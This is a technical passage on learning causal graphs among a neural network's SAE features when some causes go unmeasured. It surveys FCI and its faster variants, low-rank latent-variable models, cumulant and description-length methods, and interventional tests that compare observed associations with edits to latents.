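If an omitted U affected both B and C, A and C would be correlated given B. For example, suppose that B = A + E + U + ε_B and C = B + U + ε_C, and that every variable on the right except B has variance 1. The partial correlation between A and C given B is then −0.22. With enough inputs, FCI detects this correlation and keeps the edge between A and C, so B → C is no longer visible.

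### Adding the order of the layers

In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser describe how a researcher can give FCI background knowledge that some groups of variables precede others, or that the members of a group don't cause one another. Layer order provides both kinds of knowledge. An edge between features in different layers gets an arrowhead at the later feature, and an edge within a layer gets two arrowheads because features in the same layer can't affect each other within a forward pass.

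FCI can combine these marks with the test results to orient more edges. One more feature can determine the orientation of the edge between B and a later feature C. Let E be a feature from B's layer or an earlier one, with an edge to B. Layer order guarantees that this edge has an arrowhead at B. The orientation of the edge between B and C then depends on whether E and C can be separated.

| Relation between E and C | Edge between B and C |
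|---|---|
| Independent given a set that does not contain B | B ↔ C |
| Independent only given sets that contain B | B → C, visible |
| Dependent given every set | B o→ C, unless another feature determines it |

In the first case, B can't influence C, because E and C would then be dependent. In the four-feature example, A plays the role of E. Layer order rules out an effect of C on B, so FCI can find the bidirected edge without D.

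Layer order can also reduce the number of tests. If two features have no edge in the MAG, some set of their measured ancestors separates them. These ancestors all lie in layers before the later of the two features, so FCI only needs to condition on features from those layers. With ten features from each of six layers, FCI can test a feature in the first layer against one in the second by choosing conditioning sets from the other nine features in the first layer, instead of from all 58 others.

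This restriction avoids an error that can arise when a layer-12 feature, Z, copies a layer-11 feature that causes two other layer-12 features, X and Y. Conditioning on Z could separate X and Y and wrongly remove the edge between them. FCI never conditions on Z for this pair, so it keeps the correct edge, X ↔ Y. If the layer-11 feature is also in the graph, FCI can condition on it and correctly remove the edge.

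The arrowheads from layer order are valid only if the researcher hasn't filtered the prompts in a way that depends on the features. FCI allows for such selection, but Colombo and colleagues explain that a tail at X on an edge between X and Y then means that X influences either Y or the selection, and an arrowhead at X means that it influences neither. Suppose the researcher keeps only prompts that the model answers correctly. A late feature that affects the answer then influences the selection, so all its edges should have a tail at its end, where layer order would put an arrowhead.

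### Faster versions of FCI

The Possible-D-SEP step can make FCI very slow. Colombo and colleagues consider it infeasible when the Possible-D-SEP sets contain more than about 30 variables. A set of 30 variables has about a billion subsets, and FCI may have to test many of them for each edge.

Their alternative, RFCI (Really Fast Causal Inference), skips this step. It conditions mainly on neighbouring variables and runs some extra tests before orienting an edge. With enough data, the tails and arrowheads are still correct, but RFCI may keep edges that FCI would remove. In simulations, the two algorithms made similar numbers of errors, but only RFCI was fast enough for large graphs.

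None of RFCI's extra edges has a tail, so they don't add false causes, but they can suggest a hidden confounder that isn't there. In one example, RFCI kept an edge X1 ↔ X5 that FCI removed. RFCI's output would have been the same if an additional hidden variable had influenced both X1 and X5. A researcher who finds an important bidirected edge with RFCI can retest that pair with larger conditioning sets.

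FCI+ returns the same PAG as FCI but searches for separating sets more efficiently. Claassen (2013), in *Learning Sparse Causal Models is not NP-hard*, proves that the number of tests it needs grows no faster than

$$N^{2(k+2)}$$

for $N$ variables with at most $k$ neighbours each. This growth is polynomial if $k$ is fixed, but the bound can still be enormous. For 60 features with at most three neighbours each, it is about $6 \times 10^{17}$, ignoring constants. The actual number of tests may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a practical running time.

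GFCI (Greedy Fast Causal Inference) first searches for a graph that scores well on fit and simplicity. It then uses independence tests to remove more edges, and combines orientation rules from both methods, according to *How do some Bayesian Network machine learned graphs compare to causal knowledge?* (Constantinou, Fenton and Neil, 2018). In the four-feature example, the first stage would have to fit the data with a DAG, which might include the false arrow A → C. GFCI would later remove that edge after a test showed that A and C are independent.

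| Algorithm | Search | Output |
|---|---|---|
| FCI | Tests given all subsets of the Possible-D-SEP sets | A complete PAG |
| Anytime FCI | Stops at a chosen size of conditioning set | May keep extra edges; tails and arrowheads remain correct |
| RFCI | Tests given neighbours, with additional checks | May keep extra edges, none of them with a tail |
| FCI+ | Uses smaller sets of candidates | The same PAG as FCI |
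| GFCI | Starts from a high-scoring graph, then tests | A PAG |

FCI and its variants work poorly on graphs with hubs, which are variables with many neighbours. *Causal Structural Learning Via Local Graphs* (Chen, Drton and Shojaie, 2021) proposes a version that chooses conditioning sets only from variables on short paths between the two variables being tested. For some graphs with hubs, the computation it needs grows polynomially, while FCI's grows exponentially. Graphs of neural network features may well have hubs, since a feature for the language of a text can affect many later features. Anytime FCI or RFCI is a reasonable first choice for a few dozen features, because both limit the size of the conditioning sets.

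### PAGs for explaining a classifier

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser proposed PAGs that relate a classifier's output to human-readable features of its input, such as the shape of a bird's wing, rather than to features inside the network.

Sani and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 simulated images containing combinations of horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles. Each image's label depended only on vertical bars and circles, but rectangles were more common in images with a circle or a horizontal bar. They trained a classifier to predict the label, then ran FCI on its predictions and the presence of each shape except the circle.

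FCI returned a bidirected edge between the rectangle and the prediction, and identified the vertical bar as a possible cause. The structure resembles the four-feature example, with the omitted circle as U, the rectangle as B and the prediction as C. The horizontal and vertical bars correspond to A and D, though here they are correlated.

The known generating process determines the labels, not the classifier's predictions, so the classifier could have used rectangles as a clue. Its accuracy suggests it made little use of them. The labels are partly random, so even the best possible predictor would be right only about 81% of the time. The classifier reached 81% on new images, and using rectangles in addition to the other shapes would have lowered that accuracy or left it unchanged. The bidirected edge is therefore probably correct for the classifier as well.

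The next experiment used 3,538 photographs of birds in nine groups. The classifier was about 87% accurate on test images. Sani and colleagues combined 312 yes-or-no annotations into 26 attributes and ran FCI on 50 bootstrap samples, with conditioning sets of at most four variables. For each attribute, they recorded how often FCI identified it as a cause or possible cause of the prediction. FCI identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape most often.

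They also studied a pneumonia classifier with about 75% accuracy, using 239 chest X-rays, 120 with pneumonia and 119 without. The variables were seven findings from radiologists' reports. Across 100 bootstrap samples, atelectasis (partial lung collapse), infiltration and effusion (fluid around the lungs) were stable causes or possible causes of the prediction. FCI sometimes connected them to it with → and sometimes with o→.

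Neither dataset has a ground truth, because nobody knows which attributes the two classifiers use. Sani and colleagues judged the results by plausibility and acknowledged that they had no expertise in birds or lungs. Their stability score also counts → and o→ equally, so an attribute could score 100% even if no sample ruled out a hidden confounder as the source of the entire association.

### PAGs from attention matrices

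In *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023) learn a PAG from a single input. Its nodes are tokens, so an edge relates two words of a review rather than two features of the network.

The method uses the attention matrix $A$ from the network's last attention layer. Row $i$ contains the weights with which token $i$ combines information from all the tokens. If $V$ is the matrix of their value vectors, the output of the layer is $Z = AV$. Rohekar and colleagues treat the dimensions of these vectors as samples, and assume that the values of different tokens are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The covariance between the tokens' outputs is then

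$$C_Z = A A^\top.$$

They compute partial correlations from this matrix and use them in an algorithm similar to FCI, which produces a separate PAG for each input.

A theorem shows that this PAG represents the true causal graph behind the input if each sequence comes from a structural causal model over its tokens, the network was trained on such sequences, and the network represents each token by a unique output vector. The derivation of $AA^\top$ also assumes linear relationships and Gaussian noise. Ordinary text is unlikely to meet these conditions. Rohekar and colleagues also note that errors in the network's predictions can distort the attention matrix, which can cause errors in the independence tests and the graph.

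The formula causes another problem. In the network they used for text, attention weights are always positive, so every entry of $AA^\top$ is positive too, and two tokens can never have a negative or exactly zero correlation. For example, if two of three tokens each give 80% of their attention to themselves and 10% to each of the others, their outputs have a correlation of 0.26 under this formula. The algorithm may or may not treat such a pair as independent, depending on the test's threshold, and this can determine where it finds colliders.

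For film reviews, Rohekar and colleagues used the graphs to find small sets of words whose removal changed the predicted sentiment. In 60-token reviews, these sets averaged 3.5 tokens, compared with 6.4 and 13.1 for two methods based directly on attention weights. The graphs can therefore guide a search for influential words, but these results don't show whether the graphs' edges are correct.

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, apply a similar interpretation to GPT models that predict moves in Othello and chess. They tested the models on random sequences of legal moves, which differ from the real games used in training. The models were more likely to make a legal next move when the attention matrix gave high confidence in a causal structure. This result does not test the individual edges of that structure.

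No preprint from 2025 or 2026 appears to have learned a PAG over SAE latents, but the search was limited and could easily have missed one. In closely related work, *Revealing Multimodal Causality with Large Language Models* (2025) runs FCI on factors that a language model identifies and labels in data such as text and images. Its graphs describe the data, not the language model's computation. FCI needs only a table of feature values, so running it on SAE latents would be straightforward. Collecting enough data for the tests and checking the result would be harder.

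### What a PAG cannot settle

FCI draws weaker conclusions than PC, but it can still wrongly rule out an effect when a test misses a real dependence. Suppose that in the four-feature example B has a weak effect on C, with a coefficient of 0.2, in addition to the effect of U on both. A and C then have a correlation of 0.11. With 300 inputs, a test at the 5% level misses this correlation about 55% of the time. When it does, FCI removes the edge between A and C and will usually return B ↔ C, which wrongly implies that B has no effect on C. A bidirected edge is therefore convincing evidence against an effect only if the tests had enough power to detect the dependence that the effect would create.

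Colombo and colleagues found that FCI tends to identify too many colliders in finite samples, which can create long chains of false bidirected edges. A conservative version of FCI reduces this problem by orienting a collider only if the middle variable is in none of the separating sets it finds. The researcher can also repeat the analysis at several significance levels, as *causal-learn Tutorial 06* recommends, and check which edge marks change.

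Many of the remaining edges may have circles. In the four-feature example, A influences B, but FCI can't establish this even with layer order. To do so, FCI would need another feature, from A's layer or an earlier one, that is connected to A and separated from B by A. If the researcher measured no such feature, more inputs won't remove the circle.

A bidirected edge also doesn't describe the hidden cause. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) distinguishes reconstructing the hidden variables, which requires further assumptions, from learning how the measured variables are related despite confounding. In a feature graph, B ↔ C might result from an omitted feature, from leakage into both readings, or from a difference between tasks in the dataset. If bidirected edges connect B, C and E to one another, one hidden feature might drive all three, or three hidden features might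 each drive a different pair.

The PAG is least informative when one omitted feature influences all 60 measured features. In general, no conditioning set then makes any pair independent, so FCI keeps all 1,770 edges. It finds no colliders, because a collider requires two features without an edge between them. Without layer order, every edge has a circle at both ends. Layer order adds arrowheads, but the edges between layers still have a circle at the earlier feature, so the graph doesn't show which features affect one another.

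## Modelling an omitted component that affects many features

FCI can often identify an omitted feature that affects two or three measured ones, but it can do little with one that affects all of them. The language of the text is a likely example. Suppose that each of $p$ measured features equals the same omitted feature U plus its own noise,

$$X_i = U + \varepsilon_i,$$

and that U and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. No measured feature affects another, but any two have a correlation of 1/2. Conditioning on other features weakens this correlation, because together they provide an estimate of U. The estimate is never perfect, so some correlation always remains. Given $k$ other features the partial correlation is $1/(k+2)$, and given all the rest it is $1/p$.

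With 20 features, this is 0.05, or five standard errors from zero in a sample of 10,000 independent inputs, so a test will usually keep all 190 edges. *Robust causal structure learning with some hidden variables* (Frot, Nandy and Maathuis, 2017) proposes estimating the omitted component first, then learning the graph from what remains.

### Splitting the inverse covariance matrix

The method works with the inverse of the covariance matrix, because an off-diagonal entry of the inverse is zero exactly when two features have no partial correlation given all the others. If the researcher had measured everything, the inverse would have four blocks,

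$$K = \begin{pmatrix} K_O & K_{OH} \\ K_{HO} & K_H \end{pmatrix},$$

where $O$ stands for the measured features and $H$ for the omitted ones. For Gaussian variables, the log-density is $-\tfrac12(x^\top K_O x + 2x^\top K_{OH}u + u^\top K_H u)$ plus a constant. Completing the square in $u$ and integrating it out leaves a Gaussian over the measured features alone, with inverse covariance

$$\Sigma_O^{-1} = K_O - K_{OH}K_H^{-1}K_{HO} = S - L.$$

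This expression is called the Schur complement. $S$ describes how the measured features depend on one another when the omitted ones are held fixed, so it is sparse (mostly zeros) if each feature has few direct connections. $L$ represents the effect of the omitted features, and its rank is at most the number of those features. *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization* (Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky, 2010) gives a way to recover both parts from data.

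In the example, $S$ is the identity matrix, each entry of $K_{OH}$ is −1, and $K_H$ is $p+1$, so every entry of $L$ is $1/(p+1)$. The difference $S - L$ has $p/(p+1)$ on the diagonal and $-1/(p+1)$ elsewhere, which gives the partial correlation of $1/p$ found above. But the off-diagonal entries of $S$ are all zero, so it correctly contains no edges.

Suppose that $X_1$ also affects $X_2$ with a coefficient of 0.5. With 20 features, the entry of $\Sigma_O^{-1}$ for this pair is −0.524. The entries for $X_1$ paired with each other feature are −0.024, and those for all remaining pairs are −0.048. The entry for the real connection is much larger in magnitude than the others, which a matrix of rank one can explain.

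To estimate the two parts, Chandrasekaran and colleagues solve

$$\min_{S,L}\; -\ell(S-L) + \lambda\big(\gamma\|S\|_1 + \operatorname{tr}(L)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the Gaussian log-likelihood. The term $\|S\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries of $S$, which pushes many of them to zero. The trace of $L$ equals the sum of its eigenvalues, so penalising it favours a low rank. The constraints are that $L$ has no negative eigenvalues and $S - L$ has only positive ones. The problem is convex, so the solver can't get stuck in a local optimum.

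The rank of $L$ estimates the number of omitted components, but when there are several, $L$ doesn't determine each one, because different mixtures of them produce the same matrix. With a single component, $L = vv^\top$ for some vector $v$, and the weighted sum $v^\top X$ estimates U up to scale. In the 20-feature example, this is the unweighted sum of the features, and its correlation with U is 0.98. The researcher can examine the inputs where the sum is largest, work out what it represents, and add it to the graph.

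$S$ also connects two features that affect the same third one, so it is not yet a causal graph. Frot and colleagues invert $S$ to obtain the covariances with the omitted components held fixed, then run GES, which assumes causal sufficiency and searches for the best-scoring DAG. In a feature graph, layer order makes this search largely unnecessary, because the researcher can use the adjusted covariances to regress each feature on those from earlier layers.

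### When the split is possible

The data determine only the difference $S - L$, so the method needs a way to decide whether an entry belongs to $S$ or $L$. This is hard if $L$ is sparse too. In the four-feature example, U affects only B and C. If those four features were part of a 60-feature graph, $L$ would have 16 non-zero entries out of 3,600. The solver might well assign them to $S$, which would bring back the false edges.

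When a measured feature has many true effects, such as a language feature that drives 50 others, the solver may make the opposite error, attributing those effects to an omitted component and removing true arrows. The method therefore suits graphs where a few omitted components each affect many features and no measured feature has many connections.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues make this precise with two quantities. The first, $\xi$, measures how far $L$ concentrates on a few features. It is 1 in the worst case and about $\sqrt{h/p}$ at best, for $h$ omitted components and $p$ measured features. The second, $\mu$, is at most the largest number of non-zero entries in any row of $S$. Their guarantee requires

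$$\mu\,\xi \le \frac{1}{6}\left(\frac{\nu\alpha}{\beta(2-\nu)}\right)^2,$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\nu$ depend on the covariance matrix. By definition $\nu$ is at most 1/2 and $\alpha$ cannot exceed $\beta$, so the right-hand side is at most 1/54. Since $\mu$ is at least 1, the condition requires roughly 2,900 measured features for every omitted component. No graph over 60 features can satisfy it.

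The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can work without it. Frot and colleagues simulated 50 measured variables and up to ten hidden ones, each of which affected 70% of the measured variables. With 50 samples, no method did well on the confounded data. With more samples, their method recovered the undirected edges better than GES alone. It also beat GES applied after regressing out the leading principal components, even though they used the true graph to choose the number of components. In a harder test, 5 to 30 hidden variables each affected between 15% and 70% of the measured ones, and their method still did better than the others.

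*Discussion* (2012), a comment published alongside the original method, asked whether the method would perform as well as a purely sparse model when nothing is hidden. When Frot and colleagues ran simulations without hidden variables, all the methods performed similarly, so allowing for an omitted component seems to reduce performance little in practice.

The theoretical cost in data is higher. If each feature has a bounded number of connections, Chandrasekaran and colleagues need a sample proportional to $p$, whereas a sparse model without hidden variables needs one proportional to $\log p$. Yu and Honorio (2026), in *Provable Guarantees and Efficient Learning of Structural Equation Models with Latent Confounders*, extend the guarantee to directed graphs, with a sample size of order

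$$n \gtrsim \max\{s\log p,\; rp\}$$

for $s$ edges and $r$ omitted components. For 60 features, 100 edges and three components, this is only about 400. But the bound leaves out constants, including the square of the covariance matrix's largest eigenvalue. In the example with a single U, that eigenvalue is $p+1$, so the second term grows like $p^3$. With 60 features it is already about 220,000 before the remaining constants.

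Yu and Honorio's algorithm places the feature with the smallest diagonal entry in $S$ last in the causal order. It uses that feature's row to find the arrows into it, then removes the feature and repeats. This can fail if the last feature has very little variation of its own, as a near-copy of another feature does. Ordering features by layer avoids the problem when they come from different layers. Yu and Honorio's experiments were fairly easy, with at most 30 variables and two confounders whose coefficients were a quarter of those between measured variables.

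### Thousands of omitted features

For network activations, the assumption that few components are omitted is probably the first to fail. Suppose that 1,000 omitted features each make a small, random contribution to all 60 measured ones. Together they account for half of each measured feature's variance, and independent noise accounts for the rest. $L$ then has full rank, 60, so there is no low-rank part to remove. Two measured features typically have a correlation of only about 0.016. But with 10,000 inputs, around 520 of the 1,770 pairs test as dependent at the 5% level, compared with 88 expected by chance.

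An effect-size threshold of 0.05 would remove nearly all of these edges. Low-rank modelling is more useful for a few strong influences, such as language, topic or prompt format, whose effects a threshold can't remove. A network may well have both kinds of influence.

The researcher can check the low-rank assumption by using gradients, as before, to estimate what the omitted SAE latents and the SAE error term contribute to each measured feature. The assumption is reasonable if a few eigenvalues dominate the covariance matrix of these contributions, but not if the eigenvalues are all of similar size.

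Omitted features in the middle layers raise another difficulty because measured features can affect them. If X affects an omitted feature that affects 50 measured ones, X has 50 indirect effects. But X is independent of those 50 features given the omitted one, so these effects appear in $L$. A graph learned from $S$ therefore omits them.

Frot and colleagues prove their result for linear models with any noise whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, so the data don't have to be Gaussian. They also give a version based on rank correlations, for variables that become linearly related after a strictly increasing transformation. This version doesn't cover SAE latents, because the cut-off at zero maps many different inputs to the same value.

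Nonlinearity also makes the rank harder to interpret. Suppose U is symmetric around zero, and half of the features respond to U and half to its absolute value. The two groups are then uncorrelated, and $L$ has rank two although only one feature is missing. Omitted features that switch a connection on or off are a more serious problem, because subtracting a matrix can't represent an effect such as B influencing C only in French text.

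Some leakage from superposition fits the model. If a few omitted features leak into many readings, they add a low-rank matrix to the covariance and so subtract a low-rank matrix from the inverse covariance. The method can therefore remove these shared errors, unlike the measurement-error corrections discussed earlier.

### Using non-Gaussian data

If X and Y are the only observed variables, their covariance can't distinguish X → Y from Y → X or from a hidden common cause, but the rest of their joint distribution sometimes can. SAE latents are strongly non-Gaussian, so methods that rely on non-Gaussianity may be able to distinguish these cases.

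*Learning Sparsest Linear Causal DAGs with Latent Confounders via Higher-Order Cumulants* (Cai and Hara, 2026) uses cumulants, which extend variance and covariance to higher orders. For example, the third-order cumulant of a single variable measures its skewness. In a linear model, every variable is a weighted sum of independent sources (the hidden causes and the noise terms), so each cumulant is a sum of contributions from the sources that affect all the variables in it.

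This makes it possible to count sources. Suppose X affects Y and the two share $\ell$ common causes. X then has $\ell+1$ sources, which are the common causes and its own noise. Y has $\ell+2$, because it receives all of X's sources plus its own noise. If X didn't affect Y, Y would also have $\ell+1$. Cai and Hara arrange the cumulants that involve X in one matrix and those that involve Y in another. The ranks of these matrices equal the two counts, so they give both the number of common causes and the direction of the effect.

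Even unlimited data may leave several graphs possible, because a hidden cause can sometimes swap roles with a noise term without changing the distribution. Cai and Hara choose the graph with the fewest edges, and report that their method works better than earlier methods on finite samples.

The number of common causes again limits the method. One common cause requires cumulants up to order four, two require up to order six, and ten require up to order 16. The count for each pair of features includes measured common causes as well as hidden ones, because the first step treats every other feature as hidden.

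High-order cumulants are very hard to estimate from sparse activations. For an SAE latent that is active on 1% of tokens, with exponentially distributed strength, the average of its sixth power over 10,000 independent tokens has a standard error about three times the true value. Reducing this error to 10% of the true value would take about nine million tokens. Modelling two common causes is therefore already difficult, and modelling ten is infeasible. The bend at zero also violates the linear model, and may cause the method to detect common causes that don't exist.

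### Choosing the shortest description

In *Causal Discovery with Hidden Confounders using the Algorithmic Markov Condition* (2023), Kaltenpoth and Vreeken add a hidden variable when it shortens the description of the data. In the 20-feature example, a DAG without U needs 190 arrows, while one with U needs 20. Their score for linear Gaussian models adds $\tfrac12\log n$ to the description length for each arrow, so with 10,000 inputs the graph with U gives a description about 780 nats shorter and fits just as well.

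Their algorithm, CDHC, first learns an ordinary DAG. For each variable, it proposes a hidden cause for the surrounding group of parents, children and the children's other parents. It adds or removes group members as long as the score improves, then learns a new graph that includes the hidden cause. It keeps the best proposal and repeats until nothing improves the score.

The guarantee assumes that the hidden causes are independent and that each has its own group of at least four measured variables, with few other arrows into the group. Sixty features therefore allow at most 15 hidden causes. Two hidden causes that each affect every feature violate the assumption, because each has too many arrows into the other's group. Language and topic could easily be such a pair. The low-rank method can handle this case in principle.

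In simulations with 50 variables, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken measured how well CDHC identified the confounded variables, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result. CDHC scored 0.43 with one hidden cause of five variables and 0.15 with five such causes, while GFCI scored 0.22 and 0.01. In theory, CDHC won't infer hidden causes that don't exist if it has enough data and the true model is among those it considers. This guarantee doesn't apply when a linear model is fitted to thresholded activations.

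### Predicting confounding with a trained model

In *FoundCause*, Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) trained a transformer with 139 million parameters on synthetic datasets with known causal graphs. Given a new table of data, the model predicts the causal arrows between variables and, separately, the probability that each pair of variables shares a hidden cause.

For the second prediction, the model contains a set of learned vectors that act as candidate hidden causes. It estimates the probability $s_{ik}$ that candidate $k$ affects variable $i$, then combines the candidates as

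$$1 - \prod_k (1 - s_{ik}s_{jk}),$$

and adjusts the result using statistics of the pair. One candidate can affect many variables, so this design can represent a widespread component.

Blöbaum and colleagues tested the confounding predictions by hiding variables and measuring the F1 score for the affected pairs. They compared FoundCause with FCI and with CDFM, another pretrained model.

| Test data | FCI | CDFM | FoundCause |
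|---|---|---|---|
| New datasets from the training generator | 0.197 | 0.111 | 0.299 |
| Five networks, hiding variables with several effects | 0.202 | 0.126 | 0.152 |
| Fourteen benchmarks, hiding random variables | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.087 |

FoundCause did best on data like its training data, but FCI did better when the hidden variables had several effects, which is the test closest to widespread confounding. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 score of 0.087 on the benchmarks would mean that over 90% of flagged pairs were wrong. Removing the confounder module and retraining raised the F1 score for directed edges from 0.531 to 0.571, so predicting confounding didn't help the model predict directed edges. Each version was trained only once, so the difference may partly reflect chance.

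The assumption most likely to fail for activations is that they resemble FoundCause's training data, which came from general-purpose simulations with at most 50 variables and 599 samples. With so few samples, two SAE latents that are each active on 1% of inputs would rarely be active together. A researcher could instead train such a model on activations, hiding features with known effects so that the correct answers are available for training.

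### Testing the methods on a network

None of the tests described here used features from inside a neural network, and it is unclear whether anyone has run such a test. A simple one would start with a measured feature that interventions have shown to affect many others, such as a feature for French text. The researcher would delete that feature's column from the data and check whether each method recovers it from the remaining features.

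Kaltenpoth and Vreeken ran a similar test with bacterial genes. They withheld a gene known to regulate the seven others in their dataset, and CDHC needed only 60 measurements to find a hidden cause connected to five of them. A researcher could repeat this test with hundreds of features in a network, deleting several at once to learn how many omitted components each method can handle.

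## Checking edges by intervening on the network

The graph-learning methods described so far infer causes from how features vary together. A researcher can also test an edge directly by editing one feature and measuring the other. The learned graph reduces the number of experiments needed, because the researcher only has to test the edges it contains.

### Comparing "do" with "see"

To test an edge between X and Y, the researcher intervenes on X and compares the resulting change in Y with the change predicted from the observational data.

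| Result | Explanation of the edge |
|---|---|
| Changing X changes Y | X is an ancestor of Y |
| X and Y are dependent, but changing either one leaves the other unchanged | A hidden common cause, or selection of the prompts |
| Changing X changes Y, but by a different amount than observation predicts after adjusting for measured causes | X is an ancestor of Y, and the two also share a hidden cause |

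If the two features come from different layers, the researcher only needs to edit the earlier one.

In the four-feature example, the omitted feature U drives both B and C. Across prompts, C rises by 1/3 for each unit of B, or by 1/2 after adjusting for A. If the researcher raises B by one unit, C doesn't change, so B does not cause C. If B did affect C with a coefficient of 0.2, C would rise by 0.7 for each unit of B across prompts after adjusting for A, but by only 0.2 under the intervention, because the other 0.5 comes from U.

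Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu (2024), in *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits*, state both tests formally, adapting them from a 2017 paper by Kocaoglu and colleagues. Under a faithfulness assumption, X is an ancestor of Y exactly when setting X to some value changes the distribution of Y. The "do-see" test for a hidden common cause applies when Y is not an ancestor of X. The two share a hidden cause exactly when

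$$P(y \mid do(x), do(w)) \neq P(y \mid x, do(w))$$

for some values of X and Y. Here $w$ is a setting of other measured features, which must include all the measured parents of X and Y except X itself.

The test sets these parents by intervention because adjusting for them statistically can create a dependence. Suppose one hidden feature drives X and M, another drives M and Y, and M affects Y. M is then a collider between the two hidden features, so conditioning on it connects X to Y even though they share no hidden cause. If all the effects are 1 and all the independent sources have variance 1, Y falls by 0.2 for each unit increase in X among inputs with the same M. Setting M by intervention removes this false sign of confounding.

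Neural networks also allow a stronger version of the ancestor test. Elahi and colleagues describe a model in which Y is 1 exactly when X differs from a hidden coin flip. Whether an experimenter sets X to 0 or 1, Y is 1 half the time, so its distribution reveals no effect. A researcher studying a network can run the same prompt with both values of X and see Y flip every time. Researchers can therefore catch such effects by recording the change in Y on each prompt before averaging.

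A difference between the two predictions doesn't always mean that a hidden cause exists. Suppose B affects C with a coefficient of 1 and nothing confounds them, but the reading of B contains independent error. If B has variance 3 and the error has variance 1, the observational data predict that C changes by only 0.75 for each unit increase in the reading. Fitting a straight line to a curved relationship can cause a similar discrepancy. The two predictions can also agree when hidden causes exist, because the effects of two omitted features may cancel.

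### Running the test

For an SAE latent with activation $z$ and direction $d$, the researcher chooses a new activation $z'$ and replaces the activation vector $h$ with

$$h' = h + (z' - z)\,d.$$

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that this edit keeps the SAE error term. If the researcher instead rebuilds $h$ from the edited latents alone, Y may change because the error term is missing. A null edit ($z' = z$) reveals this problem because it changes nothing under the formula above, but under the other method it changes Y by whatever the missing error term contributes.

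The researcher must also choose the replacement value $z'$. Ablation sets the latent to zero or to its average, patching copies its value from another prompt, and steering adds a chosen amount. For a latent that is active on 1% of tokens at strength 10, the average is 0.1. Setting the latent to 0.1 is nearly the same as setting it to zero on the tokens where it is active, but on the other tokens it introduces a weak activation that may never occur naturally. Patching avoids such values, but the result can depend on which prompt supplies the replacement. McGrath and colleagues used replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation and found that the results varied substantially between them, so they recommend averaging over a reasonably large number.

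After the edit, the researcher should measure many later features, because changes in most of them suggest general damage. If Y is an SAE latent, it is better to read its value before the activation threshold is applied, since an influence too weak to activate the latent would otherwise go unnoticed.

Almost any edit will change Y slightly. Random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so an edit of length 10 would change Y's input by about 0.3. The researcher should therefore compare the result with edits of the same length in, for example, 100 random directions. The directions of other active SAE latents are a stricter control, because later layers are more likely to use them.

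Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, show why such interventions need randomly chosen latents as controls. They selected SAE latents associated with wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two Gemma 3 models, then set each latent to zero, set it to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. They measured how far each edit moved the gap between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the strongest wrong one. When they edited latents at the question or answer-option tokens, the average shift was 0.187 for the selected latents and 0.146 for randomly chosen active ones. At the final token of the prompt, the selected latents' shift of 0.154 would have looked like evidence of a causal role without the controls, but the random latents produced a larger shift of 0.237.

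The controls did not match the selected latents exactly in activation frequency or edit size. After Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for edit size and context, only the difference at the answer options remained distinguishable from zero. Raising a latent by four standard deviations had a larger effect on average than raising it by one, but the effect grew steadily as the edit got stronger in only about half of the latent–prompt pairs.

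### Association and intervention for SAE latents

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* examines how much observational and interventional evidence differ for SAE latents. It takes a model output $F(h)$, here the log-probability of the correct answer, and an edit $\Delta(h)$. The first-order effect of the edit, averaged over prompts, is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h)^\top \nabla F(h)\big],$$

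which requires one backward pass per prompt. The observational prediction, $\rho$, multiplies the average edit by the slope from a linear regression of the output on the latent's activation.

The paper proves that observations alone don't generally determine $\alpha$. Let $V$ contain the directions in which the observed activations differ from one another, and let $\zeta$ be perpendicular to all of them. For any observed activation $h_1$, the function

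$$F(h) + \zeta^\top(h - h_1)$$

gives the same output as $F$ on every observed prompt. But it responds differently to an edit that leaves $V$, and a suitable choice of $\zeta$ can make this response any number at all. A correlation, a probe coefficient or an independence test therefore cannot determine the size of the effect, or even its sign.

In the paper's experiments, each group of evaluation prompts with the same task, answer and length had at most 11 members. Activations within a group differed in at most ten directions, so a typical steering edit lay almost entirely outside $V$. This limitation matters less for a graph learned from 10,000 varied prompts, whose activations may span the whole layer.

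Hidden confounding remains a problem in larger samples. A second theorem splits $\rho - \alpha$ into three terms. The first term is non-zero when the output responds nonlinearly, so that a regression line across prompts has a different slope from the average gradient. The second term appears when the edit's size varies with the model's sensitivity to it, as often happens with ablation. The third, an omitted-variable term, arises because other parts of the activation vary with the latent across prompts but stay fixed during the edit.

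Steering B with C as the output reproduces the do-see comparison. When B is one unit higher across prompts, U is on average 1/3 higher. Steering raises B without changing U, and C depends on U with a coefficient of 1. The omitted-variable term is therefore 1/3, which is the whole difference between observation and intervention. The paper also gives a simpler case with two identical coordinates, in which the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate predicts an effect of 1, but editing that coordinate has no effect on the output.

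The experiments covered GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For latents chosen by a feature-importance method called FDFI, the median first-order effect was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the regression slope, depending on the model. Among latents chosen for their large slopes, the response to a small steering edit was typically 130 to 400 times smaller than the slope, but the gradient predicted this response almost exactly. When ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted the correct sign in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the regression.

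The regression did badly partly because it used only the last token of each prompt. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the latents that FDFI selected had a real first-order effect under ablation, but the regression predicted almost no effect for them. Nearly all of these latents were never active at the last token. A regression on averages over all positions largely fixed this problem, but it still overestimated the effects. A feature graph learned from last-token readings would also miss the effects of features that are active only at earlier tokens.

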